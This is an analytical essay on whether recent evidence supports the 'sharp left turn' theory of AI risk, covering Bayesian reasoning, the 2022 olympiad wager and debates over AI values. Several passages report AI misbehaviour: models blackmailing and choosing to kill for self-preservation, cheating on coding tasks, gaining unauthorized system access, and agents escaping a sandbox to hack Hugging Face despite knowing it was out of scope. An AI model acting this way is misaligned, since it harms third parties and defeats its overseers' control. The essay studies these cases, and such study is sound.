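(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 48.6%

Good behaviour is barely evidence against the theory in this case, which is roughly Soares's position. But if someone thought good behaviour was only 30% likely under the theory, the same calculation would put the theory's probability at 24%.

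In the first case, the remaining probabilities for bad behaviour are 10% if the theory is true and 5% if it is false, so seeing bad behaviour should raise their confidence to two thirds.

| Chance of good behaviour if the theory is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence after good behaviour | Confidence after bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 48.6% | 66.7% |
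| 30% | 95% | 24% | 93.3% |

The average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, is always the original 50%. In the middle row, for example, good behaviour has an overall chance of 92.5%, and 0.925 × 48.6% + 0.075 × 66.7% comes to 50%. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence, and Yudkowsky wrote an essay about it in 2007. If a result would raise someone's confidence, they have to accept that its absence would lower it.

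A defender can therefore say that misbehaviour is strong evidence for the theory and good behaviour is weak evidence against it, as in the middle row. But a defender can't count misbehaviour in the theory's favour and give good behaviour no weight. Ten independent cases of good behaviour like the one in the middle row would still bring the 50% down to about 37%. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because models from the same few companies have a lot in common, so their results aren't independent.

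Observed good behaviour is also weaker evidence against the theory if monitors miss some of the bad behaviour. In the bottom row, the model has a 70% chance of misbehaving if the theory is true and a 5% chance if it is false. If monitors catch only half of this misbehaviour, the chance that they see none is 65% if the theory is true and 97.5% if it is false, so a clean report lowers confidence in the theory to 40% instead of 24%.

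Anyone reassured by Claude's apparently clean record in the spring of 2026 was relying on an inaccurate record. In July, after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

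### Alien or human?

In the online appendix to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares do count misbehaviour as support. They list six cases that they think look just like what we should expect if AIs have alien drives:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote worms (malicious programs that copy themselves) and left itself messages.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
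- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is human behaviour. Hitler, for example, was a real person who was wildly antisemitic. They think the list fits a theory of "human drives" better, and add that such behaviour is rare.

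The list can't settle this argument, because a network that has learned from human writing will mostly misbehave in ways that people have written about, whatever drives it. Human-looking misbehaviour is therefore likely on both theories, and the two sides would need to find behaviour that is likely on only one theory. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest the strange things models do in response to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to defeat a model's training. Barnett and colleagues answer that we have no reason to expect an adversary to choose a superintelligence's inputs. That is fair, but an AI that searches hard for ways to raise its score may come across equally strange cases by itself.

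The list is better evidence against the view that AIs are easy to make nice, and Yudkowsky and Soares also use it that way. By conservation of expected evidence, they should then accept that a year without such cases would have favoured that view.

Human drives might not be good news. Barnett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, and argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AIs that are morally similar to them. But Ruthenis bases his fears on how people have treated each other. One critic replied that people also tend to care about others and haven't destroyed the world, so the comparison with humans can support either side.

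None of the six cases is a failure past the critical threshold. The AIs involved couldn't have taken over anything, and developers were able to correct them. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the sycophantic update within days. Flattery was also predictable without the theory of a sharp left turn, because developers had trained the system to please its users. The cases show that training often has unintended results, but not that alignment gets worse as abilities spread.

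### The good news of early 2026

By March 2026, some researchers had become much more optimistic. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that because progress has been very smooth, developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

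The odds at the middle of Dalrymple's second range are about a twelfth of those at the middle of his first. If he changed his mind only because models behaved well, and thought such behaviour 95% likely if AI is safe, he must have thought it only about 8% likely if AI is dangerous. Soares would have put the second figure much closer to 95%, since he predicted in 2022 that AIs would do increasingly well on alignment tests before the turn. So most of the disagreement is about how surprising good behaviour would be if the danger were real. Dalrymple presumably had other reasons for changing his mind too, including his hopes for using AIs to supervise stronger ones.

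Some good results fit Soares's theory less well. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. One optimist pointed out that this is a crude form of self-reflection. If reflection tends to break alignment, as Soares's theory holds, we would expect the method to go badly, but it worked pretty well. This is stronger evidence than ordinary good behaviour because it tests part of the mechanism Soares proposes. He could reply that the model wasn't reflecting on its own deepest goals, but he would then need to say what kind of reflection would count.

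Other researchers are pleased with current models and still worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) wrote that most current language models are pretty well aligned. He thought it would be a close choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what an average person would, and that he would probably pick Claude, but he remained very worried about future systems. Alex Turner thinks technical research on alignment is going better than expected, but he still gave a 25% chance of doom in August 2026, according to Doom Debates' *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*.

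Anthropic similarly called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model, but said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. The two statements are compatible because a more capable system can do more damage when it misbehaves. If a model misbehaves a tenth as often as its predecessor, but each lapse does a hundred times as much harm, the expected harm is ten times greater. Risk can therefore rise without a sharp left turn, even as alignment improves.

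### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were being tested on their hacking skills in an environment with no direct internet access. Fortune (2026) reported that they found a previously unknown flaw that let them out, moved across OpenAI's network to the internet, and used stolen credentials and other flaws to reach Hugging Face's internal data.

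Some people blamed the instructions. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said that the model had done what it was asked to do. In his Korea Times column *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu blames the companies for training models to maximise narrow measures such as test scores. He sees no compelling evidence that well-trained and well-monitored models will escape human control. But evidence in the column makes it hard to blame the instructions alone. The agents reportedly noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope of their task, and carried on because the task was impossible and their peers were doing it.

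Hanania (2026), in *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, compares such tests to crashing cars without their seatbelts and airbags, which wouldn't lead us to conclude that ordinary cars are unsafe. The comparison is useful for judging chatbots that still have all their safeguards. But unlike a crash test, this test wasn't contained, and it damaged someone else's property.

Mowshowitz presents the incident as a vindication. He writes in *AI #178* that the misalignment was "of exactly the type" LessWrong had long worried about. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, which discusses related trouble with another OpenAI model, he says everything is going as predicted. LessWrong writers had indeed described AIs that know what people want and do something else to complete the task. The AI 2027 scenario, which Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, also featured AIs that cared more about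 succeeding at tasks than about their developers' rules.

But people with very different views expected this too. In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues wrote that one of the most plausible future risks was reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by means its developers didn't intend. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluations, and says persistence can make misalignment worse. So the attack is weak evidence for any theory that predicts only that such things will happen.

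The incident does count against the optimists' forecast that developers will find faults and fix them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already cheating on coding tasks in early 2025. If repairs worked as well as Barnett and colleagues expect, this kind of fault should have become rarer and milder in more capable models. Instead, a more serious version appeared more than a year later at a leading company. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Mowshowitz writes that the training itself needs fixing and that nobody yet knows how. One serious incident doesn't prove that repairs can't work, but optimists who would have treated a year without serious incidents as evidence for their forecast should accept this incident as evidence against it.

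The attack also gives some support to the weak reading of the sharp left turn, that existing methods prove insufficient as abilities grow. It gives much less to the strong reading. The models used hacking skills in a hacking test, so their abilities hadn't suddenly spread to a distant field. The trouble also built up gradually. According to OpenAI, the model that drove the attack came from training runs that began in May and June, when agents that were mostly supposed to work alone started using a shared message board. Looking back, one commentator noted that the models had probed their surroundings and communicated with each other more and more often as training went on. People then discovered and responded to the attack, which they couldn't have done after a failure past the critical threshold.

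Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether a smarter version would have tricked Hugging Face's staff, hidden the evidence, or resisted being turned off in the middle of the test. Samuel Hammond, whom the post cites, distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to avoid human control. The July models misbehaved. If later, more capable models start tricking people, hiding evidence, or resisting shutdown, that would be much better evidence for Soares.

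The incident also bears on the "human drives" theory and on Ruthenis's argument. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that the agents debated, pressured one another, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves for the group. People do these things too. The agents also did much of their scheming in messages that investigators could read later, as Ruthenis's critic had thought possible, but this doesn't rule out hidden planning as well.

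Paul Christiano told Soares in 2022 that he couldn't see why alignment methods should fail at the turn. He now says, in the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), that there is a high risk that AIs will take over within three years. He would put the risk at roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast as they could. In the host's summary, Christiano argues that training produces models that want high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the July attack developed much as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or try to take over completely.

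Christiano's worry starts from a fault that researchers can already measure and that grows more dangerous as models get better at pursuing scores. It doesn't depend on a leap in ability that suddenly reveals the model's alignment to be shallow. The events of 2026 can therefore make someone much more afraid of AI without making them any more confident in the sharp left turn.

### How far a bad lesson spreads

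In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues directly tested how far the effects of training spread by training a well-behaved model on thousands of examples of code with hidden security flaws. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts, the model began to behave badly in areas unrelated to code. It told a bored user to try expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In the original experiments, a retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

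The result surprised them, so neither side can claim to have predicted it. Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist, let this evidence from a current model count against his view. He was among those who suggested that it might be very good news, even though a small amount of training had ruined the model's behaviour, which at first seems to support the pessimists. He and others had feared that training on examples would produce good behaviour only in small areas, in a system with quite different goals. But if a few bad examples can make a model bad in general, a few good ones might make it good in general.

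The effect also depends on what the examples seem to mean. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a cybersecurity class, the model could learn to write it without starting to behave badly elsewhere.

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic led by Richard Qi reported a similar experiment with a different result. They trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which it could pass only by cheating. It learned to cheat and hack whenever it was being graded, including in a copy of the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack. On other tests it was no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, unless the researchers told it that its answer would be graded and made the grader easy to find.

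The Astral Codex Ten post calls this potentially great news, while acknowledging that it is the opposite of the earlier great news. Someone who is reassured both when bad training spreads and when it doesn't should check their reasoning, because the two results can't both be evidence for the same claim about how training generalizes. Both could still be good news if models learn general lessons about right and wrong from ordinary conversation but treat graded tasks as a kind of game. Researchers could test that hypothesis by giving models long, real jobs that resemble graded tasks.

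Such an experiment would come closer to Soares's claim than most of the incidents do. Companies train models on graded tasks because the skills carry over to ordinary work. In Hacker Opus, cheating mostly didn't carry over with the skills, and the model kept the good behaviour it had learned earlier. On Soares's theory, that good behaviour should fail once the skills generalize far enough. The next step is to repeat the experiment with more capable models and see whether the cheating stays confined to graded tasks.

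## What the bets and predictions of 2021–2022 showed

In late 2021 MIRI published transcripts of long online conversations between Yudkowsky and researchers who doubted his forecasts. The most persistent doubters were Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI. Both wanted the kind of distinctive near-term forecast that Barnett later asked for. The main result was one bet about a math competition for school students.

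### Ngo's request

Much of Yudkowsky's pessimism rests on a theory of goal-directed reasoning. According to this theory, any system good at achieving difficult outcomes will tend to get around obstacles, including its operators. Ngo asked what the theory had correctly predicted in advance.

Yudkowsky often compares the theory of goal-directed reasoning to thermodynamics. A physicist can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without finding the part that fails, because the laws of thermodynamics rule out every such machine. If the theory is equally general, Yudkowsky can reject a plan for a powerful but docile AI in the same way.

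But thermodynamics also makes predictions about machines that work. An engine that draws heat at 500 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most 1 − 300/500, or 40%, of the heat into work. Engineers have built many engines, and none has exceeded its limit. Physicists can dismiss an inventor's drawings quickly because of this record. Ngo was asking whether Yudkowsky's theory had a similar record.

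Yudkowsky accepted some evidence against his own view. In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed GPT-3, a language model that had learned many abilities from predicting text. Ngo asked how much its success favoured Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, which he thought was close to Christiano's.

### Looking for something to disagree about

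Christiano expects AI to improve fairly smoothly. In his model, a field with few people can advance in jumps, but once many people are competing, they quickly find the easy gains and progress becomes steady. He doesn't infer from this that AI is safe, or even that the danger will emerge gradually.

Christiano's model also has a vagueness problem. One reader pointed out that its predictions depend on where we draw the boundaries of a field, and asked how small startups succeed where large companies have failed. He replied that startups that make rapid, unpredictable technical progress are rare and account for a very small share of all progress.

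Yudkowsky and Christiano began their discussion with Christiano's 2018 essay on the speed of AI takeoff, which Yudkowsky criticized line by line as he read it. In the essay, Christiano argues that people mainly disagree about what will happen before superintelligent AI arrives, not after. That should have made it easy to find something to bet on.

In another conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether the approach of a dangerous AI would show up in measurements. Christiano said that AI systems improve gradually at tasks such as advancing AI research without human help, on measures such as how long the task takes and how good the result is. Yudkowsky thought we know that progress goes "whooosh" at a sufficiently high level, as it did when humans emerged from earlier hominids. He compared Christiano's demand to asking about the effect of *Homo erectus* on global warming.

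The joke is fair, since nobody could have predicted industrial civilization by measuring the air a million years ago. But an observer who measured skulls and stone tools would have seen a lot of change. Brains grew from roughly 600 cubic centimetres in the earliest *Homo erectus* to over 1,000 in later ones. Christiano proposed measuring AI's ability to do research, which is more like measuring brains than measuring the air.

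Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Yudkowsky kept saying that it should have surprised anyone who held Christiano's view. Christiano said that it wasn't particularly surprising on his view, and invited Yudkowsky to name a future result that would be. A reader of the exchange thought Yudkowsky had no easily identifiable predictions.

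Yudkowsky did offer some candidates. He named three things that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own:

- Programmers of an acquaintance's ability will earn $10 million a year.
- The world economy will double within some four-year period before the world ends.
- Somebody will spend $10 trillion on training a single AI model.

Not all of these matched Christiano's views. He doubted that many programmers would ever earn $10 million, and expected people to have faced the danger from misaligned AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on one model. He was willing to bet on economic growth, though. He expects the economy to double within four years at some point before AI pushes growth far higher, which would take growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now. Yudkowsky expects the world to end before any such doubling.

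It was hard to decide when Yudkowsky would have won. Christiano suggested paying him once the end of the world looked too close for four years of growth to happen first, for example if the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted that these conditions were rather arbitrary and that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

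Christiano also looked for things that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could earn credit for a surprising forecast. He reported that they found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". As in Kokotajlo's burning house example, the two theories differed mostly about the ending. Yudkowsky therefore has no successful forecasts to support his confidence, but that doesn't support Christiano's confidence in a smoother course.

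### The terms of the olympiad wager

The only clear disagreement was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the best young mathematicians from each country. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each. About 8% win gold medals.

Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest achieved a gold-medal score at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI systems. The Grand Challenge also required developers to publish their system's code beforehand, but Yudkowsky had said he was forecasting the technical capability, not whether anyone would meet this rule.

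Christiano put the chance of gold at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to revise his figure and, when he didn't, treated it as exactly 16%.

Christiano gave a separate 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He counted problem 6 as the hardest, but used problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). Yudkowsky didn't give a figure for this.

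Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave this a 16% probability, twice Christiano's 8%, so he earned log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of credit when it happened. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky stood to gain more because he was backing the outcome that both considered less likely.

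Christiano at first thought an AI gold medal was well over five years away. Within a week he raised his estimate of the odds after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, though no AI had improved in the meantime. He attributed his mistake to overestimating how hard tasks are in a field he knew well as a former contestant.

One reader, who had helped judge a similar competition, thought Christiano's probabilities for winning gold and for solving the hardest problem were too close together. Equation-solving programs can handle many geometry problems by brute calculation, and several other kinds of problem have mechanical solutions. The reader estimated that a specialized program might have scored 35 points in 2015 without coming close to solving problem 6. Christiano agreed that gold would depend a lot on which problems came up.

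### What happened in July 2025

Google DeepMind came close in 2024, when its systems solved four of the six problems for 28 points. One of the four was problem 6, which only five human contestants had solved. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under Christiano's rule problem 3 counted as the hardest, and the systems did not solve it. They also needed two to three days of computing, and experts had to translate the problems into a formal language.

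Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted his rules for judging the result on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. An AI could write its proofs in ordinary language and choose among many drafts, but it had to settle on one answer per problem. A company couldn't adjust its system after seeing the problems, or run it a hundred times and report the best run. He expected companies to do their own grading and would accept any result that looked defensible. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) praised his rules as thorough.

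Two companies announced success that July. Google DeepMind reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) that its model had solved problems 1 to 5 perfectly within the time limit, scoring 35 points out of 42. The model had read the original problems and written its answers in ordinary language. IMO coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students' proofs, but they didn't review the model or how Google had run it.

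OpenAI's model solved the same five problems and produced no solution to problem 6. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* records that the company had three former medallists grade each proof independently and settled the scores only once all three agreed. It also claimed 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned that small changes in format can turn a student who might not win bronze into a reliable gold medallist. For example, a team leader could give students extra time, let them work together, or submit only the best of six answers. Tao said he wouldn't comment on companies' self-reported results if they hadn't disclosed their methods beforehand. Such changes matter less for the wager than for a comparison with human contestants, because Christiano's rules allowed a system to explore many attempts in parallel. But outsiders have only the companies' word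 that they followed the other rules.

Yudkowsky won. The market paid out for "yes", and a commenter under Christiano's post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz considered the outcome not clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Neither Google's nor OpenAI's model solved Problem 6, a difficult combinatorics problem in 2025, so Christiano was right about the event he had thought least likely.

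The medal may also be weaker evidence of progress than it seemed. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Problem 3 was unusually easy for its position. More than 15% of the contestants solved it, the highest share for any problem 3 in ten years. If the organizers had chosen a typical problem 3, Yudkowsky might have lost the bet even with the same AI systems.

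### How far the result should move a neutral observer

Suppose someone in 2022 thought Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views were equally likely to be right. Yudkowsky's probability for an AI winning gold was 16%, and Christiano's was 8%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, and that person should now give Yudkowsky's view a probability of two thirds. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.84/0.92, and the probability of Yudkowsky's view would have dropped only to about 48%.

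Christiano first suggested giving Yudkowsky twice as much weight if he won the bet. One reader objected that this was far too much, because neither man had spent long thinking about the olympiad, and would have given Yudkowsky only about 5% more. Christiano largely agreed. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, and was poor evidence about which of their models of AI was right.

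Suppose there is only a 20% chance that each man's figure reflects his broader view, and that otherwise both views imply the same 12% chance of gold. The probability of gold is then 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 12.8% on Yudkowsky's view and 11.2% on Christiano's. Someone who initially gave Yudkowsky's view a 50% chance of being right should move to about 53% after a gold result.

Both men also forecast badly, which is easy to miss when comparing only the two of them. Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold. Another reader of the 2022 post gave it 30%, on a hunch that the task was easier than most people thought. By the same scoring rule, that forecast would beat Yudkowsky's by almost as much as his beat Christiano's. A third reader believed that most people working in deep learning would have said more than 16%. Someone could therefore have forecast better than Yudkowsky without any theory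 about the dangers of AI.

Forecasters in general quickly moved their predictions earlier during the wager. According to figures that Mowshowitz quotes, their median date for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. But just before the result, the prediction market still put the chance of gold in 2025 at only about 40%. Greg Burnham, previewing the contest for Epoch AI in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, was more optimistic about Google's specialized system AlphaProof, but warned that a medal might generate excitement without showing anything new.

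### A test of pace

Christiano said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard, or very abrupt, takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The second change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. So by his own account, the result supports the claim of abruptness in the strong reading of the sharp left turn.

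He also gave reasons why a medal would tell him little. He and Yudkowsky favoured similar methods for proving theorems, so it wouldn't settle much about the nature of intelligence. There was hardly any earlier trend to extrapolate. And since few people had worked on automated theorem proving, a jump there wouldn't contradict his model, which predicts smooth progress only in crowded fields. It is hard to see why he would still have moved so far toward a hard takeoff, unless he took the surprise as a sign that his forecasts were generally too narrow.

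The models' success also didn't clearly extend far beyond their training. Google gave its model extra training on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions, and general hints about olympiad problems. OpenAI said it had used general-purpose methods and done very little work specific to the olympiad, but readers disagreed about what this meant. One pointed out that a computer can check a mathematical proof once somebody translates it into formal language, so a model might have learned an internal version of such a checker without getting better at tasks where answers can't be checked. A medal won by a model trained on mathematics shows progress in that field, but is weak evidence that the model's abilities spread to others.

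The wager did not test whether alignment generalizes along with ability, because neither man forecast how a gold-winning AI would behave. A bet on whether such an AI would be harder to correct than GPT-3 might not have tested this either. Soares expected good test results before the turn, so a pessimist could have agreed with Christiano that it would be no harder. They would have needed to bet on something where the theory predicts that alignment will start to fail while people can still collect their winnings.

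When the market finally resolved, one commenter said they had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

### Do language models already know what we value?

In October 2023, Barnett argued on LessWrong that another body of evidence counted against MIRI. He said its researchers had long presented one part of alignment as very difficult, namely producing a function that could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. GPT-4 could now do roughly that, since anyone could describe an outcome to it in plain English, ask whether it would be acceptable, and usually get a sensible answer. Barnett concluded that this part was much easier than MIRI had expected, so its researchers should be somewhat more optimistic.

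A story in a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky shows what he had in mind. A man's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he has a machine that brings about any outcome he specifies. He asks for her to be far from the building. The machine makes the building explode, which hurls her body through the air. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains everything the man values. If the man asked GPT-4 today whether the explosion was an acceptable way to rescue her, the answer would be no.

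Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood the claim. He said MIRI had always been talking about getting human values into an AI's preferences, which is different from getting them into its predictions. He compared having them in the predictions to having smooth ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be part of the machine if anyone could build one, but they were never the main problem. Soares similarly said he had long thought the main difficulty was pointing a powerful mind at any chosen goal, rather than choosing the goal.

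Bensinger and Soares distinguished between understanding intentions and acting on them before GPT-4 existed, so they didn't invent the distinction to explain away GPT-4. Bensinger published an essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care* in 2013. Soares warned in the abstract of *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper he wrote for MIRI, that even a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them.

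But Barnett had said he wasn't accusing MIRI of expecting AIs to misunderstand human values. He was talking about whether people would have a usable function that captures those values, and on that question the record partly supports him. Soares's paper also treats learning what to value from labelled examples as an open problem. Readers of Yudkowsky's story about the burning building could reasonably conclude that specifying the wish was a large part of the difficulty.

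A calculation shows why both sides can be partly right. Suppose that aligning a powerful AI requires two steps, specifying human values and getting the AI to pursue them. In 2010, someone gives the first step a 10% chance of success and the second a 5% chance if the first succeeds, so the overall chance is 0.5%. If evidence from language models raises the first figure to 90%, the overall chance rises ninefold to 4.5%. The evidence therefore matters, but failure is still more than 95% likely. For someone who had given the second step a 50% chance, the overall chance would rise from 5% to 45%.

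Even the first step may be less complete than GPT-4's answers suggest. A function that scores ordinary outcomes accurately can still score strange ones wrongly, and an AI that searches for the highest score will tend to find those errors. If the function is wrong in one case in a million and the AI compares a billion plans, about a thousand plans will have misleading scores. Researchers can study this now by having one model search hard for plans that another model rates highly, then asking people to check the top-rated plans.

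Barnett's evidence on the sharp left turn is weaker than he hoped but stronger than Yudkowsky allowed. Understanding human values is an ability, so the theory predicts that it will generalize along with other abilities. But once a model has the concept, training has less to do, as with the short pointer in the reply to Fernandez. If training gets this easier task right in many different models, the second step should start to look more likely too.

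### Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts

In 2008, Yudkowsky had a much longer debate about the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, Hanson expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people improving many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself and pull far ahead of everything else.

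In 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn went through about 700 pages of this debate to find predictions that people could now check. Hanson had seen promise in Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand as millions of logical statements, and Yudkowsky had been right to dismiss it. Hanson did better on the importance of computing power and on whether AI projects would benefit from one another's work. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, but accepted that a reader who weighted the topics differently could call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson.

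A score like this depends on which passing remarks the scorer counts, and the debaters hadn't written most of them as forecasts. 1a3orn found the search for predictions so painful that the essay advises readers to ignore anyone who claims a great track record without pointing to specific predictions. A May 2022 LessWrong post, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, had already made that complaint about Yudkowsky.

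Other critics are harsher than 1a3orn. One wrote that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI from scratch, had mocked neural networks, and had underrated computing power. The critic thought the roboticist Hans Moravec had better predicted when AGI would arrive. Another thought that others had also made MIRI's correct early claims, such as that AGI was coming, and that anyone impressed by those claims should defer to the futurist Ray Kurzweil instead. A defender replied that better algorithms account for roughly half of recent progress, so Yudkowsky was hardly wrong to stress them.

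Yudkowsky has admitted part of this. He wrote that he could now imagine people scaling a system up to human level or somewhat beyond without recursive self-improvement or the other "old tricks" he had told Hanson would be necessary. He later called the success of scaling an example of the "weird surprise the Future throws at you".

If a forecast depends on events unfolding in a particular way, the forecaster should become less confident when they unfold differently. Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that he is better at predicting endpoints than the paths to them, but his record can't confirm that because no endpoint has been reached yet. His mistakes matter to anyone who accepts the sharp left turn mainly because he finds it obvious, but they don't refute the argument that evidence corrects beliefs and not aims, which readers can assess without trusting him.

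### When nobody would be left to collect

Even a sincere pessimist has good reason to refuse a bet on the end of the world, though critics sometimes treat the refusal as a sign of insincerity. Suppose an optimist offers $1,000 against $100 that humanity will survive until 2040. A pessimist who takes the bet loses $100 if people survive and gains nothing if they don't, because there will be no one to pay and nothing to buy. Someone should therefore refuse whether they are 99% sure of doom or 1% sure, so we can't infer what they believe from the refusal.

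The optimist can solve this problem by paying first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. If we ignore interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain only if he thinks the chance of doom by then is above 50%.

The bet is a weaker test of belief, however, because it also works as a loan. Doubling the money over 13 years amounts to borrowing at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which is less than many people pay on a credit card, so an optimist who needed cash might accept the same terms. To show strong belief, a pessimist would have to borrow a large sum at a rate that would be foolish if the world survived, and few lenders would trust someone who expects never to repay them.

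Long waits also make people reluctant to bet on ordinary questions, because even someone who disagrees with a market price can have better uses for the money. When someone opened a market on the olympiad wager in 2022, one trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40%. The bet looked like a bargain, but the trader complained that the money would be stuck there for years.

Refusing to state a probability is more informative than refusing to bet, because stating one doesn't put money at risk or require anyone to survive to pay. Yudkowsky did give a probability for the olympiad, and he named several events that he thought Christiano's view made too likely, so it would be unfair to say he refused to commit himself to anything. But none of those forecasts was about an AI's alignment failing as its abilities spread, and he could have made one without betting.

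## Whether withheld reasoning and intuition can carry weight

In one of their 2021 conversations, Ngo asked Yudkowsky for the probability that some unforeseen "miracle" would save humanity from AI. Yudkowsky answered that if he had one, he suspected he wouldn't publish it. When Ngo asked him to leak a little, he said it was below 10%.

People who argue with MIRI's researchers often hear a confident conclusion and some of the reasons for it, then learn that other reasons are private, too hard to explain or too long to write down. Mikhail Samin touched on all three possibilities in his review on the Alignment Forum, where he wondered why so many readers had missed the point of Soares's 2022 post. He suggested that the problem might be hard to communicate, that nobody had put enough effort into the post, that it was badly written for a general audience, or that Soares had tried hard not to communicate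 something related.

Samin gave no evidence for the last guess and didn't say what the related thing might be. Soares doesn't hint at it, and says only that he posted his draft because it seemed better than nothing. But readers can't rule the guess out, since a careful writer who was hiding something would leave no sign of it.

### Research that MIRI kept private

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called this policy "nondisclosed-by-default". He said he was only describing his thinking, not giving an argument that should convince any rational person.

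One of his reasons was that publishing could be dangerous, because he thought a good theory of alignment might also help people build more capable AI. He used two kinds of mathematics to show why this is hard to foresee. Interval arithmetic keeps track of the possible error in a calculation. If a computer knows only that a number lies between 4 and 9, it reports that the square root lies between 2 and 3. The answer is more trustworthy but no faster to compute, so a discovery like this would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop methods that can.

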